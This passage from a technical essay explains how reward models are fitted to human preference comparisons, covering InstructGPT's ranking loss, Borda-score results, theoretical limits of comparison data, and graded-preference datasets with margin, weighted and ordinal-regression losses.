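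It is hard to tell from overall agreement how many pairs are contested. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. This would happen if 84% of annotators chose the better response in every pair, and in that range the shares of annotators choosing each response are informative and the choice of curve hardly matters. It would also happen if annotators were unanimous on 46% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, in which case the shares would contain no information about the size of any gap between unequal responses. Repeated judgments of the same pairs would show which description is closer to the truth, but Whitfill and Slocum point out that preference datasets typically contain only one comparison of each pair.

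## From 2017: reward models fitted to rankings, and what orderings cannot settle

When developers collect only one judgment of each pair, they cannot estimate the strength of a preference from the share of people who chose each option. Reward models fitted to such data still assign the two options rewards that differ by a specific amount. This practice developed between 2017 and 2022 in three OpenAI projects, one of them shared with DeepMind. The teams collected comparisons mainly because people found it easier to compare options consistently than to score them consistently.

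### Clips, summaries and ranked answers

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without a programmed reward. A person watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, called them equal, or declined to compare them. A tie counted as half a vote for each clip.

Christiano and colleagues also tested whether comparisons work worse than exact scores, using a program with access to the true reward in place of the person. On the robot tasks, fitting the program's comparisons worked much better than fitting its scores, probably because the scores varied so widely in scale that they were hard to predict. In the Atari games, where they had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of feedback was consistently better. They warned that this reduction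 would not suit the robot tasks, where the relative sizes of rewards matter for learning.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts and released 64,832 comparisons. They justified using comparisons rather than ratings in a footnote citing other recent research. They usually paid for one label per pair to get as many pairs as possible, knowing that this made the labels less reliable. Where they had enough labels, taking the majority view of three people raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

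InstructGPT's team moved from pairs to rankings to collect comparisons faster. Annotators rated each response from 1 to 7, then ranked them from best to worst. The loss in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* uses only the order.

### From one ranking to many pairs

At first the team split every ranking into pairs and shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset. The reward model overfitted within a single pass, learning the training pairs too closely and doing worse on new ones. Each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so training adjusted its score eight times. The pairs from one ranking are also far from independent, because they all come from one person's ordering and can never contradict one another.

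The solution was to keep all the pairs from a prompt together in one training step and average their losses. For a ranking of $K$ responses the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_x=-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i\,\succ\, j}\log\sigma(r_i-r_j),$$

where the sum runs over all pairs with $i$ ranked above $j$. Each pair has a weight of 1/6 in a ranking of four and 1/36 in a ranking of nine, so every prompt counts equally, however many responses the annotator ranked. The model also has to process each response only once. With this change it stopped overfitting and predicted held-out comparisons much better.

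The averaging initially pushes the scores apart in equal steps. Suppose a ranking A, B, C, D arrives when all four responses have the same score. Each of the six pairs pushes the chosen response up by 1/2 and the rejected one down by 1/2, and averaging gives each pair a weight of 1/6. A wins three pairs, B wins two and loses one, C wins one and loses two, and D loses three, so the net pushes are 0.25, 0.08, −0.08 and −0.25, which are evenly spaced. Splitting a ranking into equally weighted pairs therefore starts training with a rank-to-score transform, even though nobody at OpenAI had to choose one.

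A longer ranking pushes its best and worst responses apart less. With $K$ responses, the difference between the two pushes is $2/K$, or 0.5 for four responses and 0.22 for nine.

OpenAI encouraged annotators to mark responses of similar quality as ties, then dropped the tied pairs. A tie is the most direct evidence a ranking can give that two responses differ little in quality. Some of this evidence survives, because two tied responses win and lose against the same other responses, so training on those comparisons pushes their scores the same way. In a dataset of isolated pairs, dropping ties would remove the evidence completely. Christiano's half votes keep it, since they pull the two scores together.

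### Where the gaps come from

A reward model is a neural network, so it cannot set each response's score separately. It gives similar pairs of responses similar score gaps, so disagreement across a class of similar pairs can substitute for repeated judgments of one pair.

For example, suppose that in 100 pairs one response is politer and the two are otherwise alike, and annotators choose the politer response in 60. In another 100 pairs one response corrects a factual mistake, and they choose it in 90. If the network assigns the same reward gap to every pair in a class, the best-fitting gap is $\ln(60/40)\approx0.41$ for politeness and $\ln(90/10)\approx2.20$ for corrections. The model then rewards a correction about five times as much as politeness, even though annotators judged each pair only once.

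Real data contain this kind of variation. Researchers on the summary project agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, in which both summaries came from the same trained policy, and about 80% of the time on the easiest, which compared a model's summary with a human-written one. If the share of people who favour the better summary is the same for all pairs of each type, these agreement rates correspond to shares of 77% and 89%, and to Bradley-Terry gaps of 1.2 and 2.1.

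Generalisation can supply gaps even without disagreement. The robot experiments are a good illustration, because the program that replaced the person never made a mistake. With 700 of its comparisons, the robots did nearly as well on all eight tasks as robots trained on the true reward. Noise can't explain this, but the way the model scored clips might. A clip's score is the sum of the rewards at each moment. If one clip contains moments A and D, another contains B and C, and the program prefers the first, then

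$$r(A)+r(D)>r(B)+r(C),\quad\text{so}\quad r(A)-r(B)>r(C)-r(D).$$

Siegel obtained the same comparison of gaps from gambles. As the same kinds of moments recur in many clips, the inequalities narrow down what the spacing can be.

Language reward models give one score to a whole response, but the response's features can play a similar part. If annotators prefer a correct answer without examples to a wrong answer with three, and each example is always worth the same, correctness must be worth more than three examples. This conclusion depends on each feature having a fixed worth, but correcting the dose of a painkiller can matter more than correcting the release date of a film.

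The assumption matters most across prompts. No annotator compares an answer about painkillers with a birthday poem, so the data never directly show whether the gap between two responses is larger on one prompt than on the other. The reward model estimates the relative size of these gaps from features the prompts share and from how consistently annotators judged each kind of pair.

Where annotators agree completely, the limits on training determine the gaps between rewards, because infinitely large gaps would fit the rankings best. InstructGPT's reward model was trained for only one pass through the data, because further passes quickly led to overfitting. Christiano's team penalised large weights in the network and adjusted the penalty to keep the loss on held-out data between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

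For one ranking of four responses, a penalized loss can be formed by adding $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}$ times the sum of the squared scores to the six pairwise losses. The scores that minimize it are 0.80, 0.26, −0.26 and −0.80 with $\lambda=1$, and 2.29, 0.71, −0.71 and −2.29 with $\lambda=0.1$. The penalty sets the overall size of the gaps, but the spacing is almost even in both cases. In the ranking where D recommends a dangerous dose, the step from C to D is therefore about as large as the step from A to B.

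Christiano's team also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which limits the predicted share for the better clip to at most 95%. A share of 90% then implies a gap of 2.83 instead of 2.20, and a share of 75% implies 1.25 instead of 1.10. The assumption therefore changes the ratio between the gaps as well as their size.

Accuracy tests do not measure whether a reward model has learned strength of preference. OpenAI split its annotators into five groups, trained reward models on data from four, and found that the models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for annotators in the training data. This is good evidence that the models generalise to new people. But a prediction is correct if the preferred response has the higher score, so changing the scores in any way that preserves their order would leave the accuracy the same.

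### Pooled annotators and the Borda score

So far the disagreement could have come from people who share the same utilities and sometimes err. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if people's utilities differ, the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda scores, the average share of comparisons each one wins.

They assume unlimited data, a reward model that can assign any scores, and a dataset in which every pair is equally common. They also add a small penalty on squared scores, so that a best fit always exists. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of pooled judgments that favour $a$ over $b$, and count each response as tying with itself. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score of $a$ is zero, which gives

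$$\sum_b p(a,b)=\sum_b\sigma\big(\hat r(a)-\hat r(b)\big)+\lambda\,\hat r(a),$$

with $\lambda$ rescaled to absorb the number of pairs. The left side is the Borda score of $a$ times the number of responses. The right side is an increasing function of $\hat r(a)$, and the function is the same for every response. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher fitted reward.

Real datasets contain some pairs more often than others. When a policy samples the responses independently, the same derivation without the penalty ranks responses by their chance of beating another response sampled from that policy.

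Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that a response's Borda score is its average percentile, which is the share of responses that a person values less, counting ties as half, averaged over people. This amounts to scoring everyone's ranking in equal steps. A person who values a response far more than the next best one gives it the same top score as a person who only slightly prefers it.

Their example is a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government grants for low-income students. Leaving the grants out helps the majority a little and harms poorer students a great deal, but answers that omit them win most comparisons, so the reward model scores those answers higher.

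The Borda order matches the order of average utility if each person's departures from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for every response, and if small departures in both directions are possible. This condition resembles the equal dispersions in Thurstone's Case V. The condition fails for Pell Grants because opinions about them vary much more than opinions about, say, application deadlines.

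In a simulation, a trained model behaved as the theorem predicts. The options were numbers between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its number to everyone, and an option at 0.8 or above was worth twice its number to half the people and nothing to the rest. Each option's average utility therefore equals its number, so 1 is the best option. But the Borda score is about 0.9 for options just below 0.8, drops to 0.45 at 0.8, and rises only to 0.55 at 1. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda scores.

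The team's experiment with language models is less specific but closer to practice. It used an Anthropic dataset in which half the comparisons reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness, with no labels to show the reward model which objective applied. The test prompts were jailbreaks, which are designed to elicit harmful answers. A reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 25% of cases, compared with 4% for training on harmlessness alone and 52% for helpfulness alone. Almost any way of pooling the two objectives would give a rate between those two, so this result isn't evidence for the Borda rule in particular.

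It does show that disagreement contains usable information. The team trained models that predict a distribution of scores for each response. One of these models scored harmful answers higher in 32% of cases using the average of the distribution, but in only 13% using its lowest percentile. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66% with either measure, compared with 68% for the standard model.

### A compromise that never comes first

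Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, argue that the Borda rule causes trouble even when all annotators agree. In their example, a model has three strategies for answering and cannot tell three queries apart, so it must use the same strategy for all of them. The queries take the place of voters, and each gives 2 Borda points to its best strategy, 1 to the next and 0 to the last.

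| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total utility | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3 |

C is nearly the best on every query and has the highest total, but it never comes first. A reward model fitted without a penalty to unlimited comparisons scores A at 0.47, C at 0 and B at −0.47, so training favours A.

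If C's utilities drop to 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, all three rankings stay the same, and so do the fitted scores, but C's total falls to 1.4 and A really is the best choice. A different transform would not solve the problem. If first place scores 1 and last place 0, C wins whenever second place scores more than 2/3, but C should win only under the first set of utilities.

Zhao and colleagues see C as a cautious way of reasoning, such as backtracking to check earlier steps. It takes some extra time on easy questions and prevents failures on hard ones. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they found two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without, and had the language model Gemini 2.0 Pro choose between them. It chose the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases.

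That supports only the part of the story in which the cautious answer loses close comparisons, since both answers were always correct. Pairs in which only the cautious answer was right would count in favour of caution, so the outcome depends on how common those pairs are. The judge was also a model rather than a person.

### What error-free comparisons leave open

The problem in this example extends beyond the Borda rule. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always find the model a developer most prefers using only comparisons of responses to the same prompt, even if the comparisons are error-free and unlimited in number. They assume a single developer whose preferences over models satisfy the axioms behind average reward.

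The proof uses two models and two prompts. Suppose one model gives the better answer about painkillers and the other writes the better birthday poem. One developer runs a health service and cares mostly about the painkiller answer, while another sells greeting cards and cares mostly about the poem. Both agree on which answer is better for each prompt, so they supply identical comparisons. An algorithm given identical data must return the same model to both developers, so one of them gets the wrong model.

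The argument depends on a trade-off between the prompts. If the developers could also train a model that gave the better answer to both, they could identify it from the order alone. The theorem does not show how much a developer could lose.

Zhao and colleagues give a lower bound on how much average utility training on comparisons alone can lose in the worst case. They assume that a pretrained model already has $m$ strategies and that further training teaches it which one to use for each query. There are far more possible queries than strategies or internal representations, so the model has to treat many different queries alike. Training can use unlimited, error-free comparisons of every pair of strategies on every query. Even so, for any training algorithm, there are utilities for which the best achievable model has at least a constant times $\sqrt m$ as much average utility as the trained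 one. This holds even if each query's utilities add up to 1.

The proof can be followed with 100 strategies and a model that treats all queries alike.

1. Divide the queries at random into ten equal groups. In the general case, a random division works because the model can learn only a limited number of ways to sort queries. With enough queries, each of these ways leaves the groups almost evenly mixed.
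2. Let queries in group 1 rank strategy 1 first, queries in group 2 rank strategy 2 first, and so on. All queries rank the remaining strategies in numerical order.
3. The algorithm sees these rankings and decides how often to use each strategy. It must use at least one of the ten favourites no more than 10% of the time. Say this is strategy 7.
4. Now choose the utilities. Queries in group 7 get almost all their utility from strategy 7. Every other query is nearly indifferent and gets about 0.01 from each strategy. These utilities are consistent with all the rankings.

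Group 7 makes up a tenth of the queries and receives its favourite strategy a tenth of the time, so it contributes at most 0.01 to the trained model's average utility. Everyone else contributes another 0.009, for a total of at most 0.019. A model that always used strategy 7 would get 0.1 from group 7 and the same 0.009 from everyone else. Its average utility would be 0.109, almost six times 0.019.

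The theorem doesn't predict how much an actual training run loses, because it describes a worst case, with utilities picked to exploit whatever the algorithm does, and because nobody knows how to count the strategies in a real language model. It does rule out a guarantee for any algorithm, even one that collects new comparisons during training. Zhao and colleagues also cite a more encouraging earlier result, that a suitable voting rule keeps the loss within a constant factor if the algorithm can collect a number of direct utility judgments proportional to $(\log m)^2$.

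### What noise can recover

Both proofs assume that annotators never err, but errors would help reveal strength of preference. If one utility function generates all the judgments, the errors follow the Bradley-Terry curve, and people judge each pair many times, then fitting the model recovers the utilities up to an added constant. The health service and the greeting card company would no longer supply identical data, because the health service's annotators would be more consistent about painkillers and less consistent about poems than the company's.

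Zhao and colleagues doubt that people behave this way. Annotators might be equally consistent about both prompts, since consistency depends on how easy a difference is to see. A developer would also have to know the exact relation between noise and utility in advance.

They add a theorem showing how much depends on that relation. Suppose an annotator chooses $i$ over $j$ with probability $u_i/(u_i+u_j)$, where $u$ is utility. This is the original Bradley-Terry formula, with utility equal to $v$ rather than $\log v$. Utilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on one query, and of 0.009 and 0.001 on another, both produce a vote of 90% to 10%. The votes reveal the ratio of the utilities within a query but not the size of the difference between them.

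Under this reading, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to $m$, even with unlimited noisy comparisons. It grows faster than $\sqrt m$ because the utilities no longer have to add up to the same total on every query. The usual reading avoids the problem by assuming that a 90% vote always means a gap of 2.2. Since utility is unobserved, the votes fit both readings equally well.

### Mixed populations

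Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, accept the usual reading but don't assume that all users share one utility function. Each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(x)-u(y)))$, where $\kappa$ measures how consistently people choose. With $\kappa=5$, a user picks the option with higher utility 99.3% of the time when the utility gap is 1, the largest possible. The aim is high average utility across users.

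If each user supplies one comparison, the average utility under the best policy can be higher than under the learned one by a factor of about

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}},$$

whatever the method and however many users take part. The factor is 1.08 for $\kappa=1$, 2.5 for $\kappa=5$ and 5.0 for $\kappa=10$.

This happens because the logistic curve is not a straight line, so a strong preference moves a person's vote less, in proportion to its size, than a weak one does. This can hide a good option. For example, let $\kappa=5$, and suppose 2.5% of users value option $x$ at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 97.5% value $x$ at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The first group votes for $x$ 99.3% of the time and the second 48.8% of the time, so $x$ gets 50% of the votes against every other option. Votes between any two of the other options also split evenly.

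Every vote in the dataset is therefore a tie, so the data don't distinguish $x$ from the other options. But the average utility of $x$ is 0.025, compared with just under 0.01 for the others. With many options, a method that can only pick at random will almost certainly not pick $x$, and will get about 40% of the utility that $x$ would have given.

Several comparisons from each user could in principle reveal the small group that always wants $x$. But Gölz and colleagues show that the same limit applies to voting rules, such as the Borda rule, that satisfy a relaxed form of the common requirement never to choose an option that loses to every other.

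Noise makes a difference here because the limit does not depend on the number of options. But standard RLHF falls short of what is possible. Without a KL constraint, its worst-case factor is at least about $\kappa$, roughly twice the unavoidable loss. With a KL constraint, the factor can grow exponentially in $\kappa$, and it has no bound if the two responses in a pair are not selected independently. Developers do build pairs this way. In the summary project, 12,779 comparisons paired a human-written summary with one from a particular supervised model.

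Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of comparisons, instead of fitting a reward. It comes close to the unavoidable loss with or without the KL limit.

### How far real data meet the condition

Recovering utilities from noise requires many judgments of each pair. InstructGPT's reward model learned from about 33,000 prompts with four to nine responses each, or between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before excluding ties. Most of these pairs got a label from only one contractor because of cost. In the summary project, 10 to 20% of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool, but its purpose was to check the annotators.

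A few extra labels per pair would not be enough to measure strength of preference. If three people label a pair, a two-to-one split implies a reward gap of 0.69, and a unanimous vote implies an infinite one. Even 100 judgments with 90 on one side leave a standard error of 0.33 on a gap of 2.20. Collecting 100 judgments for every pair in InstructGPT's data would have required between 20 million and 120 million judgments.

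Reward models need far less data on each pair because they pool similar pairs, and for common differences, such as politeness or length, they may be trained on thousands of judgments. For a rare and serious error, there are few similar pairs to pool, and annotators who notice the error will seldom disagree about it.

The judgments also come from different people, and a single label per pair cannot show whether they disagree because of carelessness, nearly equal options or lasting differences in taste. InstructGPT's team acknowledged that labelling examples several times would help to find where its contractors disagreed. The team added that the average preference may be the wrong target in such cases, for instance when a text mostly affects a minority group.

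## From 2022: annotators asked how much better a response is

Developers can ask annotators how strongly they prefer one response over another. Several datasets published since 2022 record a grade, such as "slightly better" or "much better", along with each choice.

Grades could distinguish cases with identical comparisons, such as the health service and the greeting card company. The two datasets would differ if the health service's annotators graded the preferred response "much better" in the painkiller pair and "slightly better" in the poem pair, while the card company's annotators did the reverse. How much this helps depends on how reliable the grades are and what number the training assigns to each grade.

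### Grades collected and grades discarded

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model and choose between two responses at each turn. They picked the more helpful one or, when trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. The interface also recorded how strongly workers preferred their choice, and Anthropic instructed them to press a button near the middle if the responses were equally good or bad. Anthropic left out comparisons with the weakest grade of preference and weighted the rest equally. This produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

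Meta used four grades: "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better / unsure". *Llama 2* (2023) reports 1.4 million graded comparisons, collected in 14 weekly batches. Over those weeks, the top grade became rarer and the lowest more common. Meta attributes this to improvements in its chat models, which meant annotators increasingly had to choose between two good responses. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) notes that Meta again collected four grades for Llama 3, but merged the top two and discarded the other two.

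NVIDIA's dataset, described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), is far smaller, but three to five annotators graded each pair from −3 to 3. Grades of 1, 2 and 3 mean that the second response is slightly better, better or much better, and negative grades favour the first response. The scale has no zero because the team wanted annotators to look closely at small differences, but annotators could reject both responses as invalid. Under the written guidelines, "slightly better" is for minor differences and matters of taste between equally correct responses, and "much better" applies whenever only one response is correct. After cleaning, 7,118 pairs remained.

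Anthropic and, for Llama 3, Meta used the grades mainly to filter pairs. Filtering gives cleaner labels, but it has the same drawback as dropping ties, as OpenAI did. If annotators grade nearly every difference in politeness as "slightly better", a reward model trained without those pairs has to learn the value of politeness from pairs that also differ in other ways.

### Whether people repeat their grades

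In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to personal memories and one without. They used a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. Three days later, ten of them judged a total of 75 of their pairs again without seeing their earlier ratings. They preferred the same answer in 34 of the 46 pairs they had first rated "much better" (74%) and in 17 of the 29 they had rated "slightly better" (59%).

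The difference is in the expected direction, but its standard error is about 11 percentage points, so chance could explain it. Because a move to "about the same" counted as a change, random answers would have matched less than half the time. The researchers concluded that slight preferences were too unreliable and kept only the 291 "much better" pairs out of 821 judgments.

Wang and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. This version weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so 3 against −3 counts nine times as much as 1 against −1. Kappa was 0.49 for the raw grades, which is moderate. The team then kept the three most similar grades for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three spanned more than two points. This raised kappa to 0.84, and dropping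 pairs whose average grade rounded to zero raised it to 0.88.

The later figures are high largely because the team had removed pairs on which annotators disagreed. For example, grades of −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33, which rounds to zero, so the team dropped that pair. Thurstone would have treated a split vote like this as evidence that the two responses are close. Such pairs made up 22% of the data.

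Preference grades also match separate ratings of the two responses. Before comparing, annotators rated the helpfulness of each response on a five-point scale. The correlation between the preference grade and the difference in ratings is 0.90. The ratings differ by three or four points in 93% of pairs with a strong preference, and most often by one point in pairs with a slight preference. Part of this agreement comes from the procedure, since annotators who had just rated both responses could make their comparison consistent with the ratings. But the comparisons also recorded finer differences, since annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal ratings.

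Meta's reward models provide a check that doesn't depend on annotators staying consistent. The table shows how often each model scored the preferred response higher, on test pairs of the kind it was trained for.

| Reward model | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
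| Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |

The models score each response without seeing the grade, yet their accuracy falls steadily from the top grade to the bottom one, where they predict the annotators' choices only slightly better than chance. The grades therefore separate clear preferences from doubtful ones.

### Margins and weights

Meta put the grades into the loss by requiring a larger gap for a stronger preference. If $\Delta$ is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one, the loss is

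$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}}=-\log\sigma(\Delta-m),$$

where the margin $m$ depends on the grade. Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for its four grades, and a smaller set of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Wang and colleagues used margins of 3, 2 and 1, and compared them with a loss that moves the grade outside the logarithm:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}}=-m\log\sigma(\Delta).$$

The scaled loss has the same effect as including a "much better" pair in the data three times.

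Suppose an annotator grades painkiller answer C "much better" than D, which recommends a dangerous dose. The reward model currently scores C 1 point higher. The table gives the loss on this pair and the push, which is how fast the loss falls as the score gap widens.

| Loss | Loss at a gap of 1 | Push at a gap of 1 | Push at a gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
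| Margin, $-\log\sigma(\Delta-3)$ | 2.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Scaled, $-3\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.05 |

The margin and the weight have about the same effect at a gap of 1, but at a gap of 4 the margin loss's gradient is five times as large as the scaled loss's. Neither loss specifies how large the gap should be, because on a single pair both keep falling as the gap grows.

The two losses produce different gaps when annotators disagree about similar pairs. The earlier votes, 60% for politeness and 90% for correcting a mistake, gave gaps of 0.41 and 2.20 under the plain loss. Suppose all annotators grade politeness pairs "slightly better" and correction pairs "much better", whichever response they prefer. Margins of 1 and 3 then change the gaps to 0.73 and 5.08, while margins of 1/3 and 1, from Meta's smaller set, change them to 0.48 and 3.10. The reward for a correction therefore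 depends heavily on the margin the developer picked.

Weights leave both gaps unchanged in this example because they multiply the votes on both sides equally. They change a gap only if annotators on the two sides give different grades or if the network cannot fit all the pairs at once. For example, if the 90 annotators who choose the correction grade it "much better" and the ten who choose the other response grade theirs "slightly better", the weighted vote is 270 to 10 and the gap becomes 3.30.

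Margins improved Meta's helpfulness model only a little.

| Margins | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

Like other accuracy tests, this one cannot show whether the margins made the score gaps more faithful to annotators' preferences. But the margins did change the gaps. *Llama 2* reports that the scores moved towards two extremes, more so with the larger margins, and Meta warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a shift.

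Wang and colleagues compared the three losses on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons for testing reward models. Models trained from scratch scored 91.5 with the plain loss, 91.5 with margins and 92.7 with weights. Starting from a model that had already learned to predict helpfulness ratings raised these scores to 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7. The team also used the three losses to train language models directly with DPO. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which another language model judges the answers, these models scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with confidence intervals of almost 3 points either way. Any benefit of the grades to the language models was too small for this test to detect.

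### Grades as shares of a vote

A third approach turns each grade into a target probability $p$ that the preferred response is better. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}=-p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

This loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta)=p$, so each target probability sets a target gap. With a target of 0.95, the gap between C and D should be 2.94. At a gap of 1, the push is 0.22 towards a wider gap, and at a gap of 4, it is 0.03 towards a narrower one. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example targets 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for four grades. The corresponding gaps are 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62, which are no less arbitrary than Meta's margins unless the probabilities have some meaning.

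Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response. Their method then assumes only that the labels are right on average. If 80% of people prefer a response and the available labels are 0, 0.5 and 1, the labels would be right on average if annotators chose 1 in 60% of cases and 0.5 in the other 40%. Individual annotators may be far off even when their average is right, as in a weight-judging competition described by Francis Galton, where the average of 787 guesses of an ox's weight was within a pound of the truth.

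Liu and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, finer labels make it harder for a reward model to fit noise, which should help it learn from limited data. They also prove that any two sets of labels that are right on average give the same expected loss, so with unlimited data, grades would lead to the same reward model as plain choices. On this reading, a grade is a quicker way to estimate how many people prefer a response.

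That makes target probabilities a poor way to record how much a difference matters. An annotator who follows the guideline must give the same top grade whether the better response avoids an obvious spelling error or dangerous medical advice.

Liu and colleagues tested the method with simulated grades. They treated a strong existing reward model as the truth and generated labels from its probabilities, so the assumption held by construction. They then trained two small language models as reward models and tested them on RewardBench. Using five labels instead of two raised accuracy from 77% to 81% for one model and from 82% to 86% for the other. These results show how much well-calibrated grades could help, but they are not evidence that people grade this way.

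In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested the effect of ties, which many developers discard. They replaced half of the training pairs with ties, keeping the total number of pairs fixed. Accuracy on RewardBench, which depends only on the order of the responses, fell slightly for both models. But the predicted probabilities, which depend on the sizes of the gaps between responses, moved much closer to the simulated truth. Their error fell from 1.04 to 0.42 for one model and from 6.48 to 0.58 for the other.

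### Testing the steps between grades

Meta spaced the four grades evenly in both sets of margins. The accuracy of the model trained without margins gives a rough check on that spacing. Treating its accuracy at each grade as a share of votes gives Bradley-Terry gaps of 1.33, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.18, from the highest grade to the lowest. "Slightly better" is then 19% of the way from the lowest grade to the highest, and "better" is 45% of the way, compared with 33% and 67% under Meta's margins. This suggests that the step up to "significantly better" is larger than the others, but the evidence is weak because a model's accuracy also depends on how easily it can detect a difference.

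Graded pairs can also test the uniform distribution behind equal-step scores and the normal distribution behind normal scores, because each distribution predicts how often two draws will be close together or far apart.

Wang and colleagues report that 22% of pairs had an average grade of zero and 33% had a slight preference. The standard deviation of the grades, 1.72, implies that about 28% were "better" and 17% "much better". The table compares these shares with the predictions of three distributions. It counts gaps below half a unit as zero, those from 0.5 to 1.5 as "slightly better", those from 1.5 to 2.5 as "better" and larger ones as "much better". Each distribution is scaled to match the 22% of pairs at zero.

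| | Zero | Slightly better | Better | Much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' grades | 22% | 33% | 28% | 17% |
| Uniform | 22% | 36% | 25% | 18% |
| Normal | 22% | 38% | 24% | 16% |
| Exponential | 22% | 30% | 19% | 29% |

The uniform and normal distributions both roughly match the grades, which give little reason to prefer one to the other. The exponential distribution predicts too many "much better" pairs. But this comparison assumes evenly spaced grades. If "better" began at a gap of 1.6 and "much better" at 3.6, the exponential distribution would fit exactly. Meta's accuracy figures are weak evidence for that kind of spacing.

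A more basic limitation is that grades for one pair per prompt cannot show whether the largest gap in a ranking tends to be at the top or at the bottom, which was the open question about the painkiller answers. A distribution of quality with an occasional excellent answer produces the same gaps between two draws as its mirror image, which has an occasional terrible answer.

Measuring how far apart ranked responses are in quality requires scores for at least three responses to the same prompt. The original HelpSteer dataset has these scores. For each of 10,000 prompts, one annotator rated four responses on five-point scales. PRISM also has them, because its participants gave numerical scores to several responses. Even a coarse scale could reveal one bad answer, because an annotator could give A, B and C the top rating and D the lowest. Distinguishing equal steps from normal scores would be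 harder, because both space four responses in almost the same way.

### Thresholds learned from the grades

Other methods try to avoid setting margins by hand. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) adjusts the margin according to the reward model's confidence. This avoids the need for human grades but adds no new information about what people want. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) bases margins on which of two preferences is stronger, much as Coombs proposed ranking the gaps between items.

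Afsharrad and colleagues keep the grades and let the data determine where one grade ends and the next begins. They use ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. Let $s$ be the score of the first response minus the score of the second. The annotator perceives $s$ with some logistic noise and reports the interval in which the result falls. With three grades in each direction and boundaries $\zeta_1<\zeta_2<\zeta_3$, the probability of grade $k$ in favour of the first response is

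$$P(k)=\sigma(\zeta_{k+1}-s)-\sigma(\zeta_k-s),$$

where $\zeta_4$ is infinite. In the version that performed best, the boundaries for the second response are the same numbers with a minus sign. The interval from $-\zeta_1$ to $\zeta_1$ stands for a tie. Training adjusts the rewards and the boundaries together to make the observed grades as probable as possible.

For example, let the boundaries be 0.5, 1.5 and 3. If the first response scores 2 points higher, the model assigns a probability of 27% to "much better", 35% to "better", 20% to "slightly better", 11% to a tie and 8% to all grades favouring the second response. If the annotator says "better", the loss is $-\log 0.35=1.04$. Widening the gap to 4 would raise the loss to 1.64, because "much better" would then be the most likely grade. The loss for "better" is lowest at a gap of 2.25, halfway between its boundaries. Each intermediate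 grade therefore has a gap that minimises its loss, as a target probability does, but the developer hasn't chosen that gap.

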